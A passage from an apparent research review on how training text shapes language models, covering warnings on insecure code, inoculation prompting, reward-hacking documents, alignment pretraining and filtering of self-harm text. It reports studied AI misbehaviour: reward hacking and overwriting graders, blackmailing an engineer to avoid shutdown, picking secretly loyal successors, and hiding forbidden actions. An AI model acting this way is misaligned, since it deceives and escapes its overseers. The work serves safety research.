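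If there were 30 outputs from each model, the plain and warned models differ by two outputs. Chance could easily produce that gap, which is what Enkhbayar means by calling the rates statistically indistinguishable. But a test with too few outputs can also miss a real difference. The 95 per cent interval for this gap runs from 14 percentage points in the plain model's favour to 27 points in the warned model's. The warning could therefore prevent almost a third of the insecure code or slightly increase it. To detect a true gap of 7 points reliably, Enkhbayar would have needed about 560 outputs from each model.

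Other comparisons are much clearer. The warned model wrote insecure code 60 points more often than the untrained one (interval 36 to 75), so the warning didn't stop it from learning the code. It also wrote insecure code 43 points more often than the model that read prose (18 to 62), so leaving out the code made a large difference, whatever the warning did. Enkhbayar adds that even prose doubles the untrained model's rate, but the difference between ten outputs and five could be chance.

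These intervals account only for random variation from sampling outputs. Fine-tuning the same model again can give a different result, and the paper reports a single rate for each kind of training text.

### The warning came out with the code

Every output of the model trained with warnings contained the warning. Training had rewarded the model for writing the warning and the code together, and it learned to do so. In about a quarter of its outputs, the warning appeared without insecure code, so the model had learned to write the warning more reliably than it had learned that the warning marks insecure code.

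Someone who asks for a login page and receives code marked "DO NOT USE" gets a useless answer, but the model hasn't endorsed the code. In the terms used earlier, it has mentioned the code as an example of bad practice.

What the model would do without the warning is a separate matter. Its overall rate of insecure code is

P(insecure) = P(insecure | warning) × P(warning) + P(insecure | no warning) × P(no warning).

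Since the warning appeared every time, P(warning) is 1 and the second term is zero, so 76.7 per cent is the rate *given* a warning. The rate without one is unknown. It could be close to 83 per cent, if the model learned to write insecure code with or without a warning, or close to the untrained model's 17 per cent, if it learned to do so only with one.

The warning can also disappear after the model has written it. A programmer may copy the function without the comment, or ask for a shorter version that turns out to lack it. A second program might summarise an account of drug use and keep the effects but drop the sentence about regret. Even a reader who sees the warning may remember only the content, as with the corrected myths that WHO warns about, and for a suicide method the content alone can do harm.

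### Shared features inside the model

Enkhbayar also looked for a cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns called features. Each feature tends to respond to a particular kind of text. One feature linked to code execution reached a strength of 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and stayed below 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar infers that the model doesn't separate describing a weakness from creating one.

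That claim goes further than the measurements support. Both kinds of output contain insecure code, so a feature that responds to such code should be active in both, just as a chemist thinks of the same substance when reading a recipe and a safety notice about it. Another feature could still distinguish the two cases, and something inside the model must differ between them, because it wrote "DO NOT USE" in only one.

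A second test has the same problem. Enkhbayar trained a simple classifier to detect the internal activity that accompanies plain insecure code, and it also gave a positive result for every warned example. This shows that the activity in the two cases has something in common, but not that it is identical.

The evidence that these features cause the behaviour is mixed. When four related features were set to zero while the model wrote, the rate of insecure code remained at 88 per cent. Fine-tuning with the features held at zero reduced the rate to 0 per cent, which suggests that they matter during learning, but Enkhbayar reports no comparison with four randomly chosen features. The statistical filter used to choose the features, described in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), tests whether a feature is associated with an outcome, not whether it causes that outcome. Enkhbayar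 also studied the features in Gemma-2-2B, which is not the model that produced the rates in the table.

Research on the word "not" suggests another explanation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open models often answer questions with a negation wrongly even though some of their internal components process it correctly. Components in the later layers favour a shortcut and override the components that work, and accuracy rose sharply when the researchers switched off the shortcut components. A model might likewise register a warning and still write the code. Larger models have the problem too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested recent open and commercial models and found that they gave the same answer with and without the negation in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, for example answering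 "Madrid" when asked for a city that is *not* the capital of Spain.

### When the user asks for a bad example

An explanation in the user's request can have a different effect from a warning written into the code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the Assistant supplied insecure code without saying it was insecure. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on the same code did not cause similar misalignment when the user had asked for insecure examples, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues, like Marks and colleagues, think that the Assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers.

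In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with the teaching context wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without it. The context removed most of the effect on the Assistant's character, but the models still learned the code. Enkhbayar measured only whether models learned the content, so the 76.7 per cent is a poor guide to whether accounts of harm marked with warnings would become endorsements.

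Tan and colleagues have an explanation for the difference. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, each preceded by the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, often in capitals. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts little pressure on the model to change its default behaviour. The pretraining loss does push less towards tokens the model already expects. If the model gives a token probability p, the push towards that token (the slope of the loss with respect to the token's score) has size 1 − p. An instruction that raises p from 0.2 to 0.9 therefore reduces the push from 0.8 to 0.1.

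On this account, a label helps only if it lets the model predict the text that follows. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo instruction, worded much like an effective one but with no mention of errors in the code, did nothing to prevent misalignment. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites later work that attributes part of the benefit to having any fixed instruction during training, so predictability may not fully explain the benefit.

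The protection is also incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested GPT-4.1 after training it on the teaching version. It looked almost entirely harmless on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question came with a classroom framing like the one in its training data, even though the framing included a statement that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect (0.3 per cent). In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a harmful persona under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character. An instruction *never* to adopt one could then bring out the persona, although the results varied a lot between training runs. The models seem to have responded more to the form of the instruction than to its meaning.

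If labels on accounts of harm worked the same way, an Assistant might pass ordinary safety tests but behave worse when someone describes their own crisis in the language of a forum.

### Disclaimers and credible sources

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested disclaimers on false facts. For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated it as true. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on each set, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The trained models generally used the false fact in practical tasks and defended it when another model argued against it. They held less firmly to absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity.

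The apparent credibility of the source made little difference. The researchers replaced the invented experts and institutions in the documents with famous ones, replaced them with other believable inventions, or removed every name and affiliation. The models' belief in the facts was about the same in all three cases. Putting technical terms into plain language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not be the reason. None of these versions attributed the claim to a source with a record of being wrong. The experiment therefore shows that models can come to believe a false claim without a distinguished source, but not that they ignore reliability. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured sources that looked trustworthy.

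One disclaimer, at the top of every document, said that the document's purpose was to make a language model believe something false. A longer one listed the false parts. Both reduced the models' belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the plausible ones. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models pointed to the disclaimer and said the documents were false, but they didn't use this information during training.

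One version did work, in which the researchers presented the material as conversations, each preceded by an instruction that set out the false story and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated any of the false claims as true. The same instruction helped less when placed above ordinary documents. Slocum and colleagues think the model learned the material as part of a role, separately from the way it normally answers. Tan's account also fits, since an instruction that contains the whole story leaves little in the conversation that the model can't already predict.

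### Warnings on accounts of drug use and self-harm

These results suggest that a sentence such as "the following post describes dangerous behaviour" would do little to stop a model from learning what the post reports. That may be acceptable or even useful when the post reports facts about a drug's effects. A statement that the writer is unreliable probably wouldn't help much either, especially if the model has learned too little about the drug for its training to contradict the claims.

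The comparison with false facts fails in one respect. "This document is false" contradicts a claim about cakes, but "Don't do this" doesn't contradict a narrator who says that a drug made them calm, because they may well have felt calm. It contradicts only their judgment that the drug was worth taking. Slocum and colleagues didn't test values or other normative beliefs, and insecure code contains no such judgment.

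The closest evidence on attitudes is mixed. In the October study of core beliefs, presenting despairing sentences as worksheet examples reduced their effect by only half. The model trained on posts by critics of eating-disorder communities had a low screening score, but those posts are more like Enkhbayar's prose than like the code marked with warnings.

Better labels may be possible. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) puts a special token before each hazardous sentence in a collection of biology texts. The loss skips that token, so the model reads the label without learning to write it, which should avoid the constant warnings of Enkhbayar's model. A second round of training then teaches the model what the label means for its behaviour. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a warning token through unsafe passages, then steers the model during generation away from continuations likely to lead to that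 token. This uses the association between warning and content that Enkhbayar found. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) extends labelling beyond code and facts by placing risky advice behind a made-up label. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, however, nearby cues can reactivate what the model learned from that advice.

To test this directly, an experimenter could train three copies of one model on the same accounts of drug use. The first would see the accounts with no label, the second would be trained to predict a warning along with each account, and the third would see the warning as context without being trained to predict it. The experimenter would then ask each copy what people report about the drug and whether to take it, and count how often the answers give the details without the warning. Another copy could be trained on accounts rewritten to explain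 the harm, since a model trained on labeled accounts still learns to predict every sentence the narrator wrote.

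## Documents that describe how AI systems behave

A model can learn what some people do and think from a forum post about taking a drug, and still answer users as a cautious Assistant. That separation is harder to keep with text about AI systems, because the Assistant is an AI system. If a model has learned from thousands of documents that AI systems cheat when they can, it is more likely to predict that an AI will cheat. When the model is running as that AI, its predictions determine what it does, so it becomes more likely to cheat. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

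In the story experiments, the Assistant picked up habits from human characters, especially those who resembled it. Documents about Claude could affect the Assistant without any such resemblance, since they name the character the model will play.

### Reading about cheating

In reinforcement learning, a model can sometimes earn a high score without doing what the user wanted, which is called reward hacking. For instance, it might tamper with the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic on whether training a model on text about reward hacking makes it do it more.

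The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two collections of synthetic documents, which are texts that one model writes to train another. One collection describes Claude as always exploiting its scoring system whenever it can, a behavior called reward hacking, while the other describes Claude as never doing so and putting the user's intent first. Both discuss reward hacking without giving examples to copy, and they use related vocabulary about equally often. The researchers then trained several base models further on one collection or the other.

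The main test used tasks that invited a little cheating, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone from its specifications. A language model checked each answer for cheating, which in this example meant exaggerating the phone's features or playing down its problems. It also checked the tested model's written reasoning for signs that it was trying to maximise its reward. The table gives the percentage of answers showing each behaviour for the two most capable models.

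| Model and problem | Before the documents | Claude never cheats | Claude always cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| XL, reasoning about reward | 0.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |

The rates themselves mean little, because an honest writer could also overdo a review that the user wanted to be persuasive. The differences between columns are more informative, but they did not appear in every model. One of the other models cheated no more after the documents about cheating, and the smallest cheated no less after the documents about honesty.

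The last row shows that even the documents in which Claude never cheats made the XL model reason about its reward more often. Some of these documents argued that following the user's intent is the best way to earn a high reward, and Hu and colleagues think this taught the model to consider reward at all. The model behaved better even though it reasoned more about reward, a focus that leads to bad behaviour. This suggests that an account of harm with a reassuring message can still make the harm more prominent in a model's reasoning.

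Hu and colleagues next trained Haiku with simple reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. The version trained on documents about cheating then agreed more often with users' political views. It also sometimes tried to overwrite the code that graded its programs, which the documents had never demonstrated. Such attempts were very rare, occurring in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent for a model trained on neither collection.

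More realistic post-training removed most of this effect. Overwriting fell to zero or nearly zero, and deception returned to its normal level under all but one of the training methods. Small increases in reward hacking remained, though some could be due to chance. More of the documents' effect remained after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, whereas fine-tuning supplies answers from outside. They tested the two methods separately and expect that using both, as developers normally do, would remove more of the effect.

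A further experiment suggests that good behaviour after post-training can hide what a model has learned. The researchers fine-tuned models to be helpful, and afterwards all the models rarely reasoned about reward. They then trained the models in an environment that rewarded cheating. All the models began to cheat more, but those previously trained on the cheating documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

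Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The setup differs from ordinary training mainly in how prominent the documents were. The two collections contained 92 million and 150 million tokens, and the models saw them all together, three times over, at the end of pretraining. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, but that is still roughly 44 million words about one habit of one AI, the length of several hundred novels.

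### Adding text about AI during pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch, which let them control what the models learned about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text. One model received ordinary data, and another received data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Others received ordinary data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and choose either well or badly. These documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. They included news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries, and made up about 1 per cent of the total.

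The misalignment score comes from 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The prompt tells the model that it is an AI and asks it to choose, and the score is the percentage of scenarios in which it picks the misaligned action. Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight ways, listing each action first in half of them, so a model that guessed or always picked the first option would score about 50%.

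The table gives the scores on scenarios drawn from articles about AI safety. The models in the last column had also gone through post-training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 33.5 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9 | 27.7 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 50.8 | 20.9 |
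| Bad examples added at the very end | 73.5 | 42.6 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Good examples added at the very end | 0.9 | 9.4 |

Good examples throughout training reduced the score from 45 to 9. The researchers had written about 2,800 of these documents for each scenario, so the model might have just learned the answers. To check, they kept back 1,503 scenarios based on textbooks and wrote no documents for them. The score on those fell from 40 to 6, so the effect carried over to new scenarios, though these covered the same kinds of risk. The good examples had little effect on the model's scores for general personality traits such as extraversion, and they did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

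The rise from 45 to 51 with bad examples is much weaker evidence. Guessing would produce about the same score as 51, so the model may just have become less consistent. The bad examples had no effect on its answers to the textbook scenarios. Stronger evidence comes from a model that received bad examples only in an extra final stage, about 1 per cent of its training. It received a tenth as many, yet it chose the misaligned action 74 per cent of the time, and 68 per cent on the textbook scenarios. Examples near the end of training evidently have much more influence on a base model.

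Post-training weakened these effects without removing them. Before post-training, the model with good examples throughout scored 35.5 points lower than the model with ordinary data (9.2 against 44.7). Afterwards it scored 24.2 points lower (9.3 against 33.5), so about two thirds of the benefit remained. For bad examples at the very end, the gap shrank from 28.8 points to 9.1, so about a third of the damage remained. Different post-training might have shrunk both effects further, because the safety examples that Tice and colleagues used were mainly about toxic requests and misuse, while the scenarios were about deception and the pursuit of power.

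The strangest result is the 20.9 in the third row. After post-training, a model that had seen bad examples throughout chose the misaligned action less often than a model that had seen none. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help post-training to target it. If so, a model could benefit from learning what misbehaviour looks like, provided later training teaches it to avoid that behaviour. But the score of the model trained on bad examples had dropped sharply partway through training, while it was still seeing them, and the researchers have no clear explanation for this. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, so they trained only one of each kind. Random variation between training runs could explain some of these oddities.

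### Stories about AI systems that behave well

In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how the company tried to prevent this. They suspected that safety training had covered ordinary chats but not situations in which the model acts on its own. They argue that in those situations the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories.

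Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This evidence fits the two-voice formula. Under that formula, safety training had improved the voice called Claude, and a different name gave more weight to the voice of an AI from fiction.

Researchers further trained base models on stories about AIs that act according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The stories weren't about blackmail. A large collection of such stories, together with documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate test, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

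Tice and colleagues tested public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. These lowered the misalignment score far less than their documents about specific decisions did. The AI was often a minor character, and most of the text was about plot and scenery. Kutasov and colleagues' stories described the AI's reasons and inner deliberation, and their models were probably more capable. Either difference could explain why fiction worked better for Kutasov and colleagues, who are unsure which features of the stories mattered.

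Reasons mattered in their other experiments too. They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the Assistant resists a temptation much like those in the test, but this lowered its misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the Assistant also discussed its values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The best training set was smaller and less like the test, and consisted of users facing ethical dilemmas and the Assistant giving careful advice. It worked as well as a set of temptations 28 times its size, and the model it produced also did better in a broader audit.

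This relates to the gap noted earlier between how a model describes itself and what it advises others to do. Here, training a model only on advice to other people changed how it behaved when it faced a dilemma itself. Training on bad advice might also change a model's own behavior, as it does in emergent misalignment.

Kutasov and colleagues also compared documents about Claude's values with the same information rewritten as questions and answers. The model learned the facts better from the documents, but the difference was smaller for open-ended questions about values. In earlier experiments, replies changed the Assistant more than stories did, but those experiments measured attitudes and habits rather than knowledge. Learning facts about Claude also didn't fully settle how the model saw itself. It still answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked,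 "what do you think?"

These methods have limits. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen the same problem. Training on temptations similar to those in the test improved the test results but not the results of separate audits. Their better methods generalized further, but they tested them only in artificial situations. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. A low blackmail rate in a fictional office is therefore weak evidence about how a model will respond to a user who describes an overdose, for example.

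### Should people stop describing AI misbehaviour?

According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (Ars Technica, 2026), Anthropic has publicly blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments don't quite establish this. Stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, and Kutasov and colleagues didn't train a model without the stories about evil ones. Tice and colleagues came closer to testing the claim when they removed most discussion of AI from the training data, which lowered the score from 45 to 31. But their filter removed far more than science fiction. The model trained on ordinary data also had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position, which pulls a score towards 50 and may account for part of the difference.

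If the explanation is right, people who write about the dangers of AI may be making those dangers slightly more likely. One proposal is for them to stop publishing such descriptions, or at least keep new and unusual ones private. Another is for developers to leave the descriptions out of training data. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project replies to readers who objected on these grounds to its scenario about dangerous AI. It accepts that the effect is real, but argues that the effect usually requires text that is extremely prominent in training and little later training to counteract it. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher whose writing inspired Tice and colleagues, says in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the problem is still "pretty hypothetical".

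The pretraining results mostly support the AI Futures Project's reply. Bad examples did no lasting harm when they were spread throughout training, as they would be on the web, but the same kind of example did lasting harm when concentrated at the end. But after post-training, the model trained on data with most discussion of AI removed was still about 6 points better than the ordinary one, so background text may have some effect, though a single author would contribute very little to it.

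Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones. After post-training, the model with good examples scored 9, compared with 28 for the model with most discussion of AI removed. Doing both gave a score of 7, so removal added little to the effect of the good examples. The comparison favours the good examples somewhat, because the researchers wrote them for the scenarios in the test but didn't tailor the filter to those scenarios. But a developer could also write examples for any behaviour that seemed important enough.

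Withholding descriptions of harmful AI behavior would make good examples harder to write. Tice and colleagues based their scenarios on published writing about AI risk, and many of their good examples show an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it. Someone has to describe the harmful action before anyone can write such an example. The case for withholding a text is stronger when it would teach a model a useful skill. Tice and colleagues mention detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model tell when someone is watching. Good examples elsewhere in the data wouldn't remove that knowledge.

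News reports about chatbots that encouraged users to harm themselves describe what an AI assistant did, so they might influence the Assistant more directly than a stranger's account of self-harm would. None of these experiments included such reports. The public needs to know about these cases, and a developer could keep the reports in the training data while adding documents in which an AI talks to the same user, recognises the danger and explains why it urges them to get help.

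## Rewriting or removing harmful text before training

*Safety Pretraining*, the paper that scattered warning tokens through unsafe passages, also tried replacing the passages. Its researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, used a language model to rewrite unsafe web pages so that they explain the harm and its risks, a method they call recontextualization. The rewritten pages came to more than 100 billion tokens. The researchers then trained new models from scratch on this material, so their results are better evidence about pretraining than results from a short fine-tuning run would be.

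### Turning web pages into lessons

The researchers first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). GPT-4o-mini scored a sample using written criteria, then two cheaper programs scored the rest, and the researchers kept the higher of the two scores for each page. This catches more unsafe pages but also flags more safe ones. Some candidate scorers greatly overrated the danger of pages. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing a "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The researchers preferred another model for scoring but chose Llama 3.1 8B for the rewriting.

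The criteria score both a text's subject and its attitude toward that subject. A brief mention of self-harm scores 3, encouraging it scores 4, and promoting harmful acts or giving instructions for them scores 5. Read literally, these rules give any text that mentions self-harm at least a 3, whether it is a recovery story, a news report or a despairing post, and attitude matters only for scores above 3.

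Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3, using one of a dozen prompts chosen at random, each for a format such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child. In the published prompts, the intended readers are children of about 11 to 14, and the model is instructed to keep the ideas, explain why a sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe even out of context. Earlier prompts had produced bland summaries that left out key details.

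In the published example, a web page shows a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent talks about racism. The original was little more than a caption and some comment buttons, so the rewriting model supplied nearly all of the explanation. The part of the conversation printed in the paper doesn't mention the city, the year or the number of victims.

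The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and explains why. They also turned these dialogues into short articles with a moral lesson.

### How much does rewriting contribute?

The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of this text. All the models then received the same post-training, which included safety examples, and afterwards refused nearly every harmful request. They began to differ when the researchers fine-tuned them on school maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after that.

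| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Warning tokens added | about 8% | about −12 |

All these steps together produced the paper's main result, a fall from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. Rewriting lowered the rate by 10 points compared with training on only the safest pages, but by just 5 points compared with training on ordinary web text. The order of the steps may also matter, since the refusal dialogues might have had a larger effect if the rewritten pages hadn't come first.

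The comparison also doesn't show that explaining the risks helped, because the rewritten pages covered subjects that rarely appeared in the safest pages, on which the other model was trained. Training a model on a plain third-person version of each page, with no explanation of the harm, would have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of covering those subjects.

The researchers' tests give little support to their argument that deleting unsafe pages risks losing a lot of factual knowledge. The average score on nine standard benchmarks was 42.8 per cent when the model was trained on ordinary text, 42.7 with only the safest pages and 43.5 with the rewritten pages added. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model trained with rewritten pages did slightly worse than the other two. However, none of these benchmarks is about drugs or mental health, so a loss of knowledge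 in those areas could have gone unnoticed.

The safety test is also a poor measure of endorsement because it measures whether the model carries out harmful requests. A model could refuse every request in the test and still tell a lonely user that self-harm is an understandable way to cope.

### What happens to one person's account

Suppose the training data contains this invented post: "I told my sister I was tired again, because that's easier than the truth. I hurt myself on Sunday. It went quiet for a while, and I don't see why that's so bad." The table shows what a model could learn from the post under each treatment.

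| Treatment | Content | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | All of it | Relief, and a defence of the act |
| Delete | None | None |
| Label | All of it | The narrator's, with a warning beside it |
| Rewrite in the third person | The act, the excuse and the brief calm | A helper's concern |
| Turn into a refusal | Little more than the subject | The Assistant's disapproval |

Deleting the post removes the narrator's defence of self-harm, but also an example of how someone hides distress. The model may still learn from a medical article that people conceal self-harm, but not from this example of someone using "tired again" to do it. Labelling the post keeps the example, but also the most harmful sentence. In the one small experiment that tested warnings, they did little to stop a model from learning insecure code.

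A good rewrite might read: "Some people who hurt themselves tell their family they are tired. They may feel calmer for a while, but the distress usually comes back. If someone you love keeps saying this, ask how they are and help them find support." This keeps the warning sign and attributes the calm to other people. It loses the sister, the narrator's voice and the argument that self-harm isn't so bad, which a chatbot user may make. A model trained only on the rewritten version has seen descriptions of people in distress but has had less training in recognising how they write.

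The rewrite also changes the speaker. In the story experiments, the Assistant picked up more from characters who resembled it. A calm adult explaining a difficult subject resembles it much more than the narrator does, so the rewrite might shape the Assistant more than the original post would have. That could be a problem if the Assistant learns to speak to a frightened adult as it would to a class of twelve-year-olds.

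The refusal dialogues would be the worst fit for this post. If the scorer took the last sentence as encouragement, it would give the post a 4, and the rewriting model would turn the narrator, who hasn't requested anything, into a user with a harmful request for the Assistant to decline. The prompt does ask for a respectful tone and, where appropriate, an alternative, but the dialogue would still train the model to turn the person away. It would be better to rewrite the post as a dialogue in which the Assistant notices the danger and asks about it.

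### Telling description from promotion

All these treatments depend on a program that can distinguish pages describing self-harm from pages promoting it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) proposed three labels, Safe, Topical and Toxic. Topical pages discuss a harm neutrally or helpfully, and Toxic pages promote it. For self-inflicted harm, Topical pages include recovery programmes and clinical guidelines, while Toxic pages include communities that promote anorexia and pages that romanticise suicide. The scheme has no obvious place for the invented post, which is neither a clinical resource nor propaganda.

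In three large web collections, Mendu and colleagues classed 2.1 to 4.1 per cent of the text as toxic and 3.4 to 10.6 per cent as topical, meaning that it discusses harmful subjects without being harmful itself. A filter that deleted everything on these subjects would probably remove more harmless text than harmful.

The team wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o and tested them on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. Across all harms, 87 per cent of the pages GPT-4o flagged as toxic were toxic (its precision), and it found 79 per cent of the toxic pages (its recall). For self-inflicted harm, precision was 59 per cent and recall was 83 per cent. The sample had only 12 toxic pages of this kind, so these figures mean 10 correct detections and 7 false alarms.

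Running a large model on trillions of tokens is expensive, so Mendu and colleagues also trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's labels. It scored 88 per cent on both measures for self-inflicted harm. These scores don't establish an improvement, because the test compared HarmFormer's labels with GPT-4o's instead of the experts', so any mistake HarmFormer shares with GPT-4o counts as correct.

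Most of HarmFormer's false positives were pages that reported a hateful or violent incident without defending it. HarmFormer was trained on labels from GPT-4o, which had made the same mistake. A developer who relied on such a filter would remove some responsible journalism about harm from the training data.

Pages that report harm often mention harmful words without using them, as do many replies to hate speech. In 2024, Gligorić and colleagues found that Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, rated 20 per cent of replies to hate speech as toxic. GPT-4 wrongly classed 9 per cent of such replies as hateful, but made fewer errors when the prompt explained the difference between using and mentioning words. Models have improved much since then, but a pretraining filter has to use little compute per page, so the weaknesses of small classifiers still matter.

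Park, Baik and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, asked medical experts in Korea to judge how likely a suicide post was to harm its readers, so that a classifier could look for that risk. Earlier research had mostly estimated the danger to the author. The two risks can differ widely, since someone pleading for help may be in great danger but pose little to others, and a cheerful author may write something very harmful.

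The experts sorted 452 posts into five categories: illegal, harmful, potentially harmful, harmless, and unrelated to suicide. Illegal posts actively encourage or assist suicide. Potentially harmful posts may trigger suicide or self-harm in some readers but leave others unaffected or even help them. The invented post probably belongs in this category. Two experts working separately agreed well (kappa 0.77), so the categories are usable. But the labels are expert predictions of harm, and nobody measured how the posts affected readers.

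As in Gligorić's study, clear definitions helped. GPT-3.5 found 66 per cent of the illegal or harmful posts when it had only the category names. With full descriptions, it found 87 per cent and raised fewer false alarms.

Park and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the Korean posts into English, then compared how well models classified the two versions. GPT-4 recognised 62 per cent of the illegal posts in Korean but 32 per cent in its own translations. The translations sometimes garbled slang and abbreviations. A model that rewrites forum posts for training could lose the same signals, and people checking its work might not notice because the result would still be fluent.

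### The case for keeping some toxic text

Removing harmful text could make a model harder to correct later if the model needs examples of such text to recognise it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using models of about a billion parameters. They trained each model on the same amount of clean web text and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that these made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

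| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. The researchers think it works better after training on 4chan because the model then represents toxicity more separately from other concepts. Suppose u is the direction for toxicity and v the direction for another concept, such as informality, both with length 1. Their overlap is

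|u · v|

and a push of size s against toxicity also moves the model by s times the overlap along the other direction. If the overlap is 0.8, a push of 10 disturbs informality by 8. If it is 0.3, the disturbance is only 3, so the developer can push harder before the writing suffers. These numbers are invented. In a tiny artificial model, the researchers found that the overlap fell as a rare kind of text became more common.

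Weak steering gives the fairest comparison, because it made both models only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions much more than the clean model's, so the 4chan model's score of 2.6 is less impressive than it looks. With supervised fine-tuning, adding the toxic text improved the score by less than two points. The models trained with 4chan posts were also more toxic before any correction, and the effects of post-training can weaken when a conversation becomes emotional. If that happened, a model trained on more harmful text would revert to worse behavior.

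The rise from 38.8 to 43.8 per cent in *Safety Pretraining*, when the model saw only the safest pages, points to the same conclusion. However, the altered losses that Wang, Finlayson and colleagues tested suggest that a model can benefit from seeing harmful text without being trained to produce it.

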